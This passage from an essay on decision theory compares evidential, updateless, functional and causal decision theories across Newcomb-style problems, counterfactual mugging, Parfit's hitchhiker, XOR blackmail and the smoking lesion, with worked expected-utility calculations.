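The last column looks right for an agent whose choice has no bearing on what she sees. All of the excluded act's probability moves to the other act under the same observation, so in the umbrella example a grey sky keeps its probability of 0.3. Taking the umbrella is worth −0.685 and leaving it is worth −1.285, so she takes it.

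But this method keeps the probability of the observation fixed in *every* problem, including those where a predictor decides what she sees. We can write the expected utility it gives to act a as

P(o) · E[U | o, a] + P(not o) · E[U | not o]

The only part that depends on a is E[U | o, a], which is the quantity she maximises under EDT. So as long as o has a positive prior probability, she makes the same choices as she would under EDT, even though she has not updated on o, and she takes both boxes in the transparent-box problem.

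One possible repair is to count the predictor's model of the agent as another instance of her. Two instances then see a full box, one in the room and one in the predictor's head, and she applies the change to both at once. Her own response can't affect the probability of what she sees, but the modelled instance's response can, because the predictor fills the real box if that instance takes one box.

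This gets the intended answer, but she must first know where all the instances of herself are. That is a demanding requirement, and some predictors may not contain any instances. A predictor who relied on letters from her former employers could be just as accurate without modelling anything like her reasoning. The repaired method would then give the same answer as EDT, even though the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy haven't changed.

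It seems better to include her responses in the prior as separate facts. "My response to a grey sky is to leave the umbrella" can be true or false on a clear day, whereas the material implication is always true then. If her habits tell her nothing about the weather, conditioning on this fact leaves the probability of a grey sky at 0.3. If a predictor has used her habits to decide what she will see, conditioning on it changes the probability of that observation, as it should. Updateless EDT treats a whole policy in the same way, which also avoids the coordination failure. However, she then needs prior probabilities for her own policies, and it isn't obvious whether these can replace the logical counterfactuals that Dai had in mind.

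### Choosing a policy after updating

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* models decision problems with graphs in which each ordinary variable has a second variable that fixes its probabilities given its causes. For the agent's decision, the second variable is her decision rule, which is the same as her policy if she makes only one decision. A predictor's forecast depends on this rule, and the rule and her observation together determine her act.

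An agent who chooses a policy but still updates on what she observes maximises E[U | policy = π, O = o], and she takes both transparent boxes. This is because, in the model, her policy is connected to her winnings through what she takes and through the forecast. Once she conditions on seeing a full box, the forecast is settled, so only what she takes makes a difference.

The paper remarks that it is difficult to construct a reasonable problem where an updating agent does something different because she chooses a policy instead of an act. The coin problem appears to be one. After seeing heads, she still values "always ask for $20" at $20 and "always ask for $10" at $10, so as a policy-chooser she asks for $20. As an act-chooser who is 90% sure of her other answer, she asks for $10. The two problems together separate the two features:

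| What the agent chooses | Does she update? | Coin problem | Transparent boxes, on seeing a full one |
|---|---|---|---|
| An act (EDT) | Yes | Asks for $10 | Takes both |
| A policy | Yes | Asks for $20 | Takes both |
| One response (UDT 1.0) | No | Asks for $10 | Takes one |
| A policy (UDT 1.1, updateless EDT) | No | Asks for $20 | Takes one |

So dropping updating and choosing policies instead of single responses are separate changes to EDT. Functional decision theory, as Yudkowsky and Soares stated it, is like UDT 1.0 in this respect. According to a footnote in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, the FDT agent doesn't update, but she selects only her response to the current observation rather than a whole policy.

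### Policies in a sequence of choices

Everitt and colleagues define two versions of EDT for repeated choices: action-evidential, in which the agent conditions on her next act, and policy-evidential, in which she conditions on her whole remaining policy. The policy-evidential rule is a detailed example of how an agent can choose policies while still updating on what she observes. The two rules are the same when only one act is left.

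Conditioning on a policy is more demanding than conditioning on an act, because the whole policy must have a positive probability. Everitt and colleagues therefore require the agent's model to give every act she might perform a positive probability. They also assume that her life is finite, because a policy for an infinite life typically has probability zero. They prove that it makes no difference whether a causal decision theorist who updates considers her next act or her whole policy, because she doesn't treat her own future choices as evidence about the world.

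The two evidential rules agree in the versions of Newcomb's problem that Everitt and colleagues tried, but they disagree in a problem about a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. The agent might later meet a kitten, which would be pleasant to stroke, but she wouldn't stroke it because doing so would be evidence that she has the parasite. Before meeting the kitten, she can pay a doctor to test her for the parasite and remove it.

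Suppose she has a 1/2 chance of having the parasite and, independently of that, a 1/2 chance of meeting a kitten. People who meet a kitten stroke it 80% of the time if they have the parasite and 20% of the time if they don't. When deciding whether to see the doctor, the action-evidential agent puts her chance of having the parasite at 1/2, because she hasn't met a kitten yet. The policy-evidential agent already treats her plan not to stroke one as evidence. The probability that she acts in line with the plan and has the parasite is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.3, and the probability that she acts in line with it and doesn't have the parasite is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45. Her chance of having the parasite is therefore 0.3/0.75 = 0.4. In the version that Everitt and colleagues calculated, the corresponding drop is enough for the policy-evidential agent to skip the doctor, whereas the action-evidential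 agent goes.

The figure of 0.4 depends on what counts as following a policy. Everitt and colleagues count every history in which her acts agree with the policy, so a history without kittens agrees with any policy about kittens. This again treats the policy as a material implication. If she conditioned on *being disposed* not to stroke a kitten, her chance of having the parasite would be 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, the same as if she had met a kitten and not stroked it.

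Their definition therefore seems to let her influence the weather. She could plan to do something very out of character if it rains, and conditioning on that plan would make rain less likely. Everitt and colleagues reply that most such plans are not *time consistent*. They allow only policies in which she would still rate each act highest when the time came to perform it. Once it was raining, she would usually rate another act higher than the strange one, so she can't adopt the plan.

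The same requirement rules out the policies that distinguish an updateless agent. For example, "Look inside Newcomb's opaque box, and take only that box whatever is there" is not time consistent, because once the policy-evidential agent had seen the million, she would rate taking both boxes $1,000 higher. She can plan her whole life in advance, but only with policies that she would still endorse after each update.

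## How do the recommendations differ when a predictor is involved?

In counterfactual mugging, Parfit's hitchhiker and XOR blackmail, someone predicts how the agent will respond to an observation she may never make. The best policy according to the prior is one that an updating agent would abandon when the time came to carry it out. EDT and updateless EDT give opposite advice in all three cases, but the probabilities that explain the disagreement differ from case to case.

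### Counterfactual mugging

In Nesov's problem, the predictor asks the agent for $100 if a fair coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, the predictor gives her $10,000, provided it expected her to pay on tails. She learns about the arrangement only after the coin has landed tails, when the predictor asks for the money.

Under EDT, she updates on tails and compares two figures:

E[U | tails, pay] = −100

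E[U | tails, refuse] = 0

So she refuses. Her choice is still good evidence about what the predictor expected, but that expectation only affects what she gets on heads, and she now gives heads a probability of zero.

An updateless agent keeps heads and tails at 1/2 each. If the predictor is never wrong, refusing is worth nothing, and paying is worth

0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = 4,950

Now suppose the predictor is right with probability r, both about people who would pay and about people who wouldn't. A payer then gets the prize on heads with probability r, and a refuser gets it by mistake with probability 1 − r:

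Pay on tails: 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × r × 10,000 = 5,000r − 50

Refuse on tails: 0.5 × (1 − r) × 10,000 = 5,000 − 5,000r

Paying is worth more when the predictor's accuracy, r, exceeds 50.5% (10,000r > 5,050). At 99% accuracy, paying is worth $4,900 and refusing is worth $50.

The predictor can be this poor because the prize is a hundred times the price. If its accuracy differs between payers and refusers, paying is still better as long as it predicts payment for payers more often than for refusers by just over one percentage point. Dai stated the same condition without a number in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, where paying is the better output if it makes a forecast of payment sufficiently more likely.

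With transparent boxes, the agent's policy affects what she is likely to see. Here she has a 1/2 chance of seeing tails whatever her policy is, and the prediction of her policy only affects what she receives on heads. Even at its prior weight, the tails term favours refusing by $50. The case for paying comes entirely from the heads term, and she knows that the coin didn't land heads. People disagree about whether it can be rational to pay then, but both sides can accept the arithmetic.

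Nesov ruled out some easy reasons for paying. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, he described a contract under which the agent would lose $1,000 to a third party if she refused the predictor. An EDT agent who heard about the game in time would sign it, and she would pay after tails because losing $100 is better than losing $1,000. Nesov's agent hears about the game too late to sign. He also made the coin deterministic, so that she can't reason that it landed heads in some parallel universe and another version of her got the money. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a LessWrong post from July 2009, raises the question of where the two 0.5s come from in that case. They can only represent her uncertainty before she heard the result.

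It also matters that the predictor will never return. LessWrong's entry on the problem mentions an argument by Yudkowsky that most people agree to pay if the predictor is a regular part of the world that often makes such offers. EDT can also recommend paying in that case. Suppose the agent expects N more rounds on average and takes her choice today as conclusive evidence of how she will respond in all of them. The coins for those rounds haven't landed yet, so each round is worth $4,950 to an agent who pays. Paying today is then worth −$100 + $4,950N and refusing is worth nothing, so EDT recommends paying if N is more than about 0.02.

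The updateless recommendation depends on which other predictors she might have met. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a rival who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused the mugger. Suppose she was certain to meet exactly one of the two, with prior probability q of meeting the rival, and that neither makes mistakes. A policy of paying the mugger is worth 4,950(1 − q) and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000q, so she should pay only if q is below about 0.33. She still has to include the rival in this calculation after she meets the mugger, because leaving it out would be updating.

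### Parfit's hitchhiker

An agent is dying in a desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she agrees to pay after they arrive. The driver can't enforce the agreement but is very good at detecting lies. In the comments on *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, AlephNeil assigned utilities of 10 to reaching the city and keeping the money, 9 to reaching it and paying, and 0 to staying in the desert.

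When an EDT agent gets to the city, she compares 9 with 10 and keeps the money. But she can work this out while she is still in the desert, so she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave her there.

If the driver never makes a mistake, a policy of paying is worth 9 and a policy of refusing is worth 0. If the driver is right 99% of the time, the figures are

Pay on arrival: 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 0 = 8.91

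Refuse on arrival: 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.10

An updateless agent therefore pays. If the driver's accuracy is r, the agent compares 9r with 10(1 − r) and pays if r is more than 10/19, or about 52.6%.

The relevant probability is her chance of reaching the city, which is 0.99 if she is a payer and 0.01 if she isn't. Under EDT, it is 1 by the time she decides. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the problem is equivalent to Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, since the driver rescues her only after predicting that she will give up a smaller sum once she has the larger benefit. They find it odd that some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. They suggest this may be because people picture dying in the desert more vividly in one problem and the spare $1,000 more vividly in the other, or because cheating the driver means betraying someone who saved your life.

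The moral explanation would also affect what EDT recommends. If an agent would feel bad enough about cheating her rescuer to lose more than 1 unit of utility, she already prefers to pay on arrival, and both theories recommend paying. The utilities of 9 and 10 are for an agent who wouldn't mind cheating him.

Paying the driver is also easier to defend than paying the mugger. A hitchhiker who pays very probably survived because she is someone who pays. A person who pays the mugger only loses $100, while the people who gained from having the same policy are those whose coin landed heads.

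### XOR blackmail

In both problems so far, the updateless agent hands over money that an EDT agent would keep. In XOR blackmail, the EDT agent is the one who pays. "XOR" is short for "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay $1,000 if she received a certain letter. The predictor sends the letter only if the house has termites or she would pay, but not both. The letter explains all this and asks for $1,000. Suppose the letter arrives and the predictor is never wrong.

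Under EDT, she pays. She reasons that if she pays, the other statement must be false, so she has no termites and loses only $1,000. If she refuses, the other statement must be true, so she has termites and loses $1,000,000.

To compare policies, we need a prior probability of termites. If it is 1%, the possible cases are:

| Policy | Termites (probability 0.01) | No termites (probability 0.99) | Expected cost |
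|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on receiving the letter | No letter; she loses $1,000,000 | Letter; she pays $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse on receiving the letter | Letter; she loses $1,000,000 | No letter; she loses nothing | $10,000 |

The updateless agent refuses. Her chance of getting a letter is 0.99 if her policy is to pay and 0.01 if it is to refuse, but her chance of having termites is the same either way. A payer therefore has the same expected termite damage as a refuser, plus a 0.99 chance of losing another $1,000.

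Weighted by prior probability, the cost in cases with a letter is $990 for a payer and $10,000 for a refuser, so these cases favour paying. In cases without a letter, the cost is $10,000 for a payer and nothing for a refuser. Being a payer moves the termite damage from the cases with a letter to the cases without one. EDT leaves out that damage because an agent who has updated on the letter considers only the cases with a letter.

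Updateless decision theory recommends refusing to pay for any predictor accuracy and any prior probability of termites below 1, because refusing saves the payment and doesn't change the chance of termites. EDT recommends paying even if the predictor is only slightly informative. With a 1% prior, EDT recommends paying whenever the accuracy is above about 51.3%. At 99% accuracy and the same prior, an agent who receives the letter has about a 0.0001 chance of termites if she pays and a 0.5 chance if she refuses.

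The tickle defence doesn't help, because an agent who receives this letter can know everything about her own character and still learn about the termites from what she does. Yudkowsky and Soares add that she pays even if she knows in advance that she will. EDT would stop recommending payment only if she gave paying a probability of zero, because she then couldn't condition on it.

Before any letter arrives, an EDT agent would spend up to $990 to bind itself to refuse. In an earlier version of the problem, which Soares and Fallenstein call Evidential Blackmail, the agent trades on the stock market and has a 0.4% chance of losing $150 million in a scandal. A message asks it for $100 million. An agent that would pay receives the message 99.6% of the time, so its expected loss is $100.2 million, compared with $0.6 million for an agent that would refuse.

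### Blackmail with a real threat

An updateless agent doesn't always refuse blackmail. Yudkowsky and Soares describe another case, in which a blackmailer has information that would cost both her and the agent $1,000,000 if it were published. She has written a program that will publish it within a day unless the agent sends her $1,000. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay.

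After the program has started, an EDT agent pays, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. An updateless agent compares policies instead. If the predictor is perfect, she refuses, because a policy of paying costs $1,000, while a policy of refusing costs nothing because the blackmailer never starts the program.

But if the blackmailer is right only 99% of the time, she will start the program against 1% of refusers by mistake. The expected costs are then

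Pay if blackmailed: 0.99 × 1,000 = 990

Refuse if blackmailed: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000

So an updateless agent now pays, as an EDT agent does. She refuses only if the blackmailer's accuracy is above 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. Refusing deters this blackmailer, but it is very expensive when deterrence fails. In XOR blackmail, her choice doesn't affect whether she has termites, so a predictor's mistake can't make refusing expensive.

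### Managing the news

In 1981, the philosopher David Lewis accused EDT of recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". He objected that an EDT agent sometimes acts to get evidence that things are going well, even when the act does nothing to make them go well. The termite letter is a good example, because her $1,000 buys her only the knowledge that her house was already sound.

Lewis had Newcomb's problem in mind when he accused EDT of managing the news. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think he was right about EDT but chose a bad example. Functional decision theory also recommends taking one box, as does Meacham's cohesive decision theory, under which an agent does what she would have wanted to bind herself to do at the start of her life. Neither theory recommends an act because it would be good news, so taking one box doesn't show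 that an agent is managing the news.

Isaacs and Levinstein introduce a case they call Torture. Captors holding a man named John have privately tossed a fair coin. They will release him unharmed if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. Before he learns the result, a light flashes in each of two rounds. If the coin landed heads, the light is green with probability 0.9 and red with probability 0.1. If it landed tails, these probabilities are reversed. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that any later flash will also be red. After each round, the captors erase his memory of it. John is certain that he makes the same choice whenever he sees red. He now sees red and doesn't know which round it is.

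If he is someone who doesn't pay, his probability of torture is 0.9. If he is someone who pays, he has to allow that this may be round 2 and that the light may be red only because he rigged it in round 1. That makes the red light weaker evidence of tails, so his probability of torture is lower. EDT therefore recommends paying.

To get exact figures, Isaacs and Levinstein add a second fair coin, which decides whether the first light is bright and the second dim, or the reverse. Every prisoner then sees exactly one dim light. Suppose John's light is dim and red.

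Suppose there are 2,000 prisoners who never pay. The first coin lands tails for 1,000 of them, and 900 of these see a dim red light. It lands heads for the other 1,000, and 100 of these see a dim red light. Of the 1,000 prisoners who see a dim red light, 900 face torture.

Now take 2,000 prisoners who always pay when they see red. Rigging can change the colour of the dim light only if the dim light comes second. Among the prisoners with tails, the dim light comes second for 500. Of these, 450 see red in the first round, and 45 of the 450 would have seen green in the second if they hadn't rigged the device. Among the prisoners with heads, it comes second for another 500. Of these, 50 see red in the first round, and 45 of the 50 would have seen green in the second. Rigging therefore gives a dim red light to 45 more prisoners who face torture and 45 more who will go free:

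| 2,000 prisoners who | Dim light red, torture | Dim light red, release | Dim light green, torture | Dim light green, release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never pay | 900 | 100 | 100 | 900 |
| Always pay on red | 945 | 145 | 55 | 855 |

John's probability of torture after a dim red light is 900/1,000 = 0.9 if he doesn't pay and 945/1,090, or about 0.867, if he does. He will spend at most $2 over the two rounds. Under EDT, he therefore pays if torture would be worse for him than losing about $61.

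The probability of torture after a dim *green* light also falls, from 0.1 to about 0.06. Whichever colour John sees, torture is less likely if he is a payer. Yet the captors torture 1,000 of the 2,000 prisoners in each row. Both probabilities can fall without lowering the overall rate because payers see red more often, and torture is more likely after red than after green.

The whole benefit comes from the possibility that it is already round 2. If John knew it was round 1, his probability of torture would be 0.9 whether he paid or not. If he knew it was round 2, it would be about 0.84 if he paid and 0.9 if he didn't, although by then there are no more flashes to rig. He would like to learn that he paid earlier, and paying now is evidence that he did. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to a company that warns you the day before each migraine and, for an extra fee, will also send false warnings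 at random. EDT doesn't recommend paying the fee in advance, because you would have as many migraines as before. But once you have received a warning, it would be good news to learn that you had paid.

An EDT agent who pays not to see inside Newcomb's opaque box at least keeps herself from later making a choice she now thinks is bad. In Torture, no later choice depends on what John learns.

### Does the charge survive?

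Updateless EDT uses the prior, under which John's probability of torture is 1/2 whether his policy is to pay or not. A prisoner who always pays sees 1.09 red lights on average, so paying costs him an expected $1.09 and gains him nothing. John therefore refuses, however much he fears torture. The updateless agent refuses the termite letter for the same reason.

The charge against ordinary EDT is harder to answer here than in Newcomb's problem. As Isaacs and Levinstein say, the one-boxers' argument from their wealth now counts against EDT, because payers are tortured just as often as everyone else and are poorer too. Among prisoners who have seen a dim red light, which is all that John has seen, payers do go free more often, and an evidentialist could cite this in reply. But this is only because payers have added 90 people to that group, half of whom will go free.

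Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a sequence of choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT, but warns that this kind of comparison has limits, because for almost any two theories someone can find a case where one does better on average. Torture is a stronger objection than a poor average would be, because we can see exactly what John gets from his choice.

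An evidentialist could try to avoid this result by claiming that seeing red *now* tells John only that he sees red at least once. His probability of torture is then about 0.84 whether or not he pays, so EDT doesn't recommend paying. Isaacs and Levinstein added the dim and bright lights to block this reply. No prisoner sees the same light twice, so the claim makes no difference. Someone who thinks that an agent with memory loss can't be fully rational can replace the two rounds with twins who are sure to choose alike. The evidentialist could also require that an act still look best once the agent is sure that she will choose it, which might change EDT's verdict. Isaacs and Levinstein reject this requirement because in some problems no act satisfies it.

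The charge of managing the news holds against ordinary EDT. Updateless EDT avoids it in both XOR blackmail and Torture because nothing in the prior connects the agent's policy with termites or with the coin. Suppose instead that 2% of people who would refuse the letter have termites, compared with 1% of people who would pay, perhaps because stubborn people put off repairs. Paying still costs $10,990 on average, but refusing now costs $20,000, so updateless EDT recommends paying. An agent who follows this recommendation is also managing the news, because she chooses her policy for what it indicates about termites, even though she doesn't believe it affects whether she has them.

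### The verdicts compared

The table below assumes that the predictor is right 99% of the time, except in the two blackmail problems, where it is never wrong. The termite and torture rows assume that the agent's policy is no evidence about the house or the coin.

| Problem | EDT | Updateless EDT | Probability responsible for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, opaque box | Takes one box | Takes one box | None, because she observes nothing relevant |
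| Transparent boxes, on seeing a full one | Takes both | Takes one | Seeing a full box: 0.99 or 0.01 by the prior, depending on her policy; 1 after updating |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | Refuses | Pays | Heads: 1/2 by the prior; 0 after updating |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | Refuses | Pays | Reaching the city: 0.99 or 0.01 by the prior, depending on her policy; 1 after updating |
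| XOR blackmail, with the letter | Pays | Refuses | Termites: 0.01 by the prior under either policy; after updating, 0 if she pays and 1 if she refuses |
| Blackmail with a real threat | Pays | Refuses | Being blackmailed: 1 or 0 by the prior, depending on her policy; 1 after updating |
| Torture, on seeing a dim red light | Pays | Refuses | Torture: 1/2 by the prior under either policy; after updating, 0.867 if he pays and 0.9 if he refuses |

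## Is choosing a policy the same as receiving evidence about it?

Under updateless EDT, an agent can still manage the news when her policy is evidence about something it doesn't affect. For example, if stubborn people are more likely to have termites, she may avoid a stubborn policy because it would be evidence that she has termites. UDT is a variant of EDT only if its agents act on such evidence.

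### Updating and supposing

A decision theory has to settle whether the agent updates on her observation before she compares her options. It also has to settle how she supposes that she takes an option, since she compares several and will take only one. She can do this in three main ways:

- She can *condition* on the option. She treats it as something she has learned and revises all her other beliefs to fit, including her beliefs about what led her to choose it.
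- She can make a *causal intervention*. She changes the option and whatever it causes, and leaves everything else as it was.
- She can use a *logical counterfactual*. She supposes that the computation behind her choice had a different output, and changes whatever depends on that output, wherever the computation takes place.

Yudkowsky and Soares use an agent who can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill to show how conditioning differs from the other two. If we learn that she took the $1, we should guess that she had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby who was paying $1,000 for $1 bills. But if we imagine that she had taken the $1 instead of the $100, we should conclude that she would have been $99 poorer.

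An agent can use any of the three with either updated probabilities or the prior. For instance, an agent using the updateless version of CDT picks the policy with the best causal effects as judged from the prior. Soares and Fallenstein describe UDT as combining two ideas, choosing policies and using logical counterfactuals. They use a case called Retro Blackmail to show why it is not enough to change CDT only by having the agent choose policies.

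The agent in this case is a trading program, and a blackmailer has a copy of its original code. The blackmailer can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million within a day. The blackmailer studies the copy and releases the virus only after becoming confident that the agent will pay.

An updateless causal agent reasons that its policy can't affect what the blackmailer finds in the copy. If it puts the chance of blackmail at q, a policy of paying costs an expected $100q million and a policy of refusing costs an expected $150q million. So it plans to pay, and the blackmailer releases the virus. Choosing its policy earlier wouldn't help, because the copy shows the agent as it was when it first started running.

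Under updateless EDT, a policy of paying is evidence that the copy would pay too. If the blackmailer is never wrong, paying costs $100 million and refusing costs nothing, so the agent refuses. An agent using logical counterfactuals also refuses, because the blackmailer runs the same computation as the agent. Retro Blackmail therefore rules out updateless CDT as a reading of UDT, but UDT could still use either conditioning or logical counterfactuals.

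### Dai's P_Y

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the "mathematical intuition" gives a probability distribution P_Y for each output Y that the agent's program S could return on an input X. The agent uses these distributions to compare outputs by expected utility, as McAllister's formula uses M.

P_Y(E) is the probability of E, a complete record of what the world-programs do, supposing that S returns Y. Dai wrote Y as a subscript and did not define P_Y as a conditional probability, so the notation does not specify which kind of supposition this is.

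Dai introduced the idea by describing the consequences of a program S returning output Y on input X, rather than some other output. Any program that calls S on X receives Y. Returning Y also has logical consequences. If another program always gives the same output as S, it must return Y on X too, even if it calculates the output by different steps. If a third program always returns the first character of S's output, it must return the first character of Y. A predictor who works out the agent's choice in her own way is like one of these other programs.

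On the evidential reading, P_Y(E) is P(E | S(X) = Y). This makes sense if the agent doesn't yet know what S will return. Someone who hasn't added 6,288 and 1,048 can be unsure of the last digit, and if one good calculator shows a 6, she should expect the next one to show a 6 too. Similarly, learning that S returns "take one box" would be evidence about what the predictor calculated. The logical consequences of an output are then whatever the agent would believe after learning that S returned it.

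Dai's account of counterfactual mugging fits this reading, since paying is the better output if it makes a forecast of payment sufficiently more likely. Soares has also said that, as far as he remembers, Dai does not endorse functional decision theory's causal graphs and hopes for a method that comes from evidential-style conditioning under logical uncertainty. His account is second-hand, but it is good evidence of the direction Dai favoured.

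It is weaker evidence about what the 2009 theory says, because asking for the "consequences" of an output does not obviously mean asking for everything the output is a sign of. For example, the stranger who buys $1 bills is not a consequence of picking one up. Dai's description would fit an intuition that supplied either logical counterfactuals or conditional probabilities.

### Supposing that a function had a different output

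Functional decision theory (FDT) is the most developed attempt to use logical counterfactuals. Under FDT, the agent chooses the act a with the highest value of

E[U | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

P is the agent's probability distribution, x is her observation, and G is a graph whose arrows show what depends on what. The *do* operator, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets one variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything downstream of it and leaves the rest unchanged. A CDT agent applies it to her physical act, while an FDT agent applies it to the output of her decision function for her current observation.

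In Newcomb's problem, the graph has arrows from this output to her act and to the forecast. When she supposes that the output is "one box", the opaque box becomes 99% likely to be full. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation *subjunctive dependence*. Two calculators working out the same sum both depend on it, so if the sum had a different answer, both would show it. If both calculators are pink, that is only a coincidence, and replacing one with a green calculator would not change the colour of the other.

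Yudkowsky and Soares describe FDT as similar to CDT because in both theories the agent cuts some correlations and keeps others. In a footnote, they also mention an "evidential version of FDT", in which the agent conditions on its function's output instead of intervening on it. They set it aside because nobody has defined conditional probabilities that work for false mathematical statements. If someone did, an agent could be close to both FDT and EDT, so which family UDT belongs to depends partly on unfinished mathematics.

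FDT also has the problem of false mathematical statements. If her function returns "one box", that is a necessary truth, like 6,288 + 1,048 = 7,336, so it is impossible for the function to return "both boxes". *On Functional Decision Theory* points out that one would still need to specify how to compute probabilities while supposing that it does. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this by giving the agent the graph in advance. They say that working out the graph from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

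*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) brought FDT into an academic philosophy journal, and its version also relies on subjunctive dependence. *operationalizing fdt* sketches several ways to construct a graph of these dependencies. One uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. The agent would rewind the inductor to a state in which it had not yet worked out the value in question. Another proposal measures how much information the arguments for two facts share. It would work even for facts the agent already knows, but it is not yet clear that the resulting graphs would match our intuitions about what depends on what.

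Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of UDT that needs neither a graph nor probabilities. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it looks for a policy and a proof that if the agent's algorithm selects that policy, the outcome follows. It adopts the first policy for which it finds such a proof.

This can go wrong because a false statement implies every statement. Suppose we use the procedure to find the best policy for an algorithm that always selects "low". The policies "high", "medium" and "low" are worth 3, 2 and 1. We can prove that the algorithm doesn't select "medium", so we can also prove that if it selects "medium", the outcome is worth 3. The procedure may then rank "medium" first. An agent that applies the procedure to itself avoids this error. If it could prove that it would not select some policy, it could also prove that the policy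 led to the best outcome. It would then select that policy, which would contradict the first proof.

The proof-based version is not a form of EDT, since it involves no conditional probabilities. But it can't handle a problem that involves a coin toss, because no policy then provably leads to one outcome. Soares and Fallenstein note that an agent maximising expected utility would have to evaluate policies conditional on having selected them, and that this could bring back one of the standard difficulties for EDT.

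### Acts with no chance of happening

EDT can't evaluate an act that has probability zero. If an agent can take either $1 or $100 and is certain that she will take the $1, EDT leaves out the $100, so she takes the $1. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with the general point that an EDT agent with an extreme enough prior could do anything.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the Cosmic Ray problem to argue that an agent who follows EDT can still choose badly even if she is not completely certain of what she will do. The agent can take either $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, in which case she will need a $1,000 hospital check-up. If she almost always takes the $1, then taking the $100 is strong evidence that a ray has hit her. Taking the $100 therefore looks like a loss of $900, so under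 EDT she takes the $1.

This happens only if she starts out extremely confident that she will take the $1. If the chance of a ray is one in a million, she takes the $1 only if she initially thought her chance of deciding on the $100 was less than about nine in a million. Her confidence is then justified, because she does take the $1. Someone who expected to take the $100 would also be right. EDT does not specify which of these beliefs she should start with.

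Conditioning on a policy helps with the ray, because a ray changes what she does without changing what she had decided to do. If she conditions on having *decided* on the $100, a ray is no more likely than before, and the policy is worth almost $100. This works as long as she is uncertain what her policy is. If she knows her own decision rule and understands the problem, she may be able to work out her policy in advance, and every other policy then has probability zero.

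There are a few ways around this, none entirely satisfactory. One is for her to evaluate the policies before she has worked out which she will choose. Dai's agent is in this position, because it doesn't know its output until it has finished calculating. But she may already have a good idea of which policy she will choose. The probability she still gives to the others may then come mostly from strange possibilities, such as having misunderstood the problem, and conditioning on one of those policies would make the strange possibilities likely.

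Another option is to treat conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio, as some philosophers recommend. P(S | A) can then have a value even if P(A) is zero, but this doesn't determine what the value should be.

She could also choose at random once in a while, so that every option has some chance of happening and she can evaluate it. In Newcomb's problem, this can make taking both boxes look better than taking one. Suppose she takes one box except when she chooses at random, and the predictor fills the opaque box for 99% of such agents but can't foresee the random choices. If she takes both boxes, she must have chosen at random, so taking both is no longer evidence that the opaque box is empty, and the box is still 99% likely to be full. Taking both is then worth 0.99 × 1,001,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $991,000, compared with $990,000 for taking one.

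A logical counterfactual doesn't involve dividing by the probability of the option, so an agent who follows FDT can be nearly certain that she will take one box and still properly compare that option with taking both. But she needs to be told what would change if her function had a different output.

### The smoking lesion

The smoking lesion problem replaces the gene in the tobacco companies' story with a lesion. Half the population has the lesion, including 80% of smokers and 20% of nonsmokers. For simplicity, everyone with the lesion gets cancer and nobody else does. An agent values cancer at −1,000,000 and the pleasure of smoking at 1,000.

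Under EDT, she compares:

Smoke: 0.8 × (−1,000,000) + 1,000 = −799,000

Abstain: 0.2 × (−1,000,000) = −200,000

So she abstains. She observes nothing before she chooses, so updateless EDT has no update to leave out. If the same percentages hold for people with a *policy* of smoking or abstaining, the calculation under updateless EDT is identical, and she also abstains.

Her verdict changes only if her policy is almost completely independent of the lesion. If it is fully independent, her chance of having the lesion is 0.5 whatever she does, so smoking is worth −499,000 and abstaining −500,000. But if a policy of smoking makes the lesion more likely by even a tenth of a percentage point, the added risk cancels the pleasure of smoking.

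Asking what an agent would have wanted to commit to earlier doesn't help, because the *ex ante* optimal policy depends on whether she judges policies by their effects or as evidence, as well as on when she compares them. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a CDT agent two binding commitments, one to take a single box in Newcomb's problem, offered before the predictor makes the forecast, and one never to smoke. She accepts the first because it causes the predictor to fill the box, and declines the second because it has no effect on her health. An EDT agent who treated each commitment as good or bad evidence could accept both.

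If we add a medical test, the two evidential theories recommend different acts. Suppose 80% of people whose policy is to smoke whatever the test shows have the lesion, compared with 20% of those whose policy is to abstain whatever it shows. The agent takes a perfectly accurate test and learns that she has the lesion. Under EDT, she knows that she will get cancer whether or not she smokes, so she smokes to get the 1,000. Under updateless EDT, she still compares −799,000 for the policy of smoking with −200,000 for the policy of abstaining, and prefers to abstain.

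She abstains even after seeing the test result, to keep the prior probability of a lesion low, although she knows she has one. In the termite and prisoner cases, using the prior kept her from managing the news, but here it makes her continue abstaining when an ordinary EDT agent would stop. A two-boxer would make a similar objection to leaving $1,000 in a transparent box. In that case, however, the predictor chose what to put in the boxes because of the agent's policy, whereas her policy did not cause her lesion.

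### Does UDT ignore the correlation?

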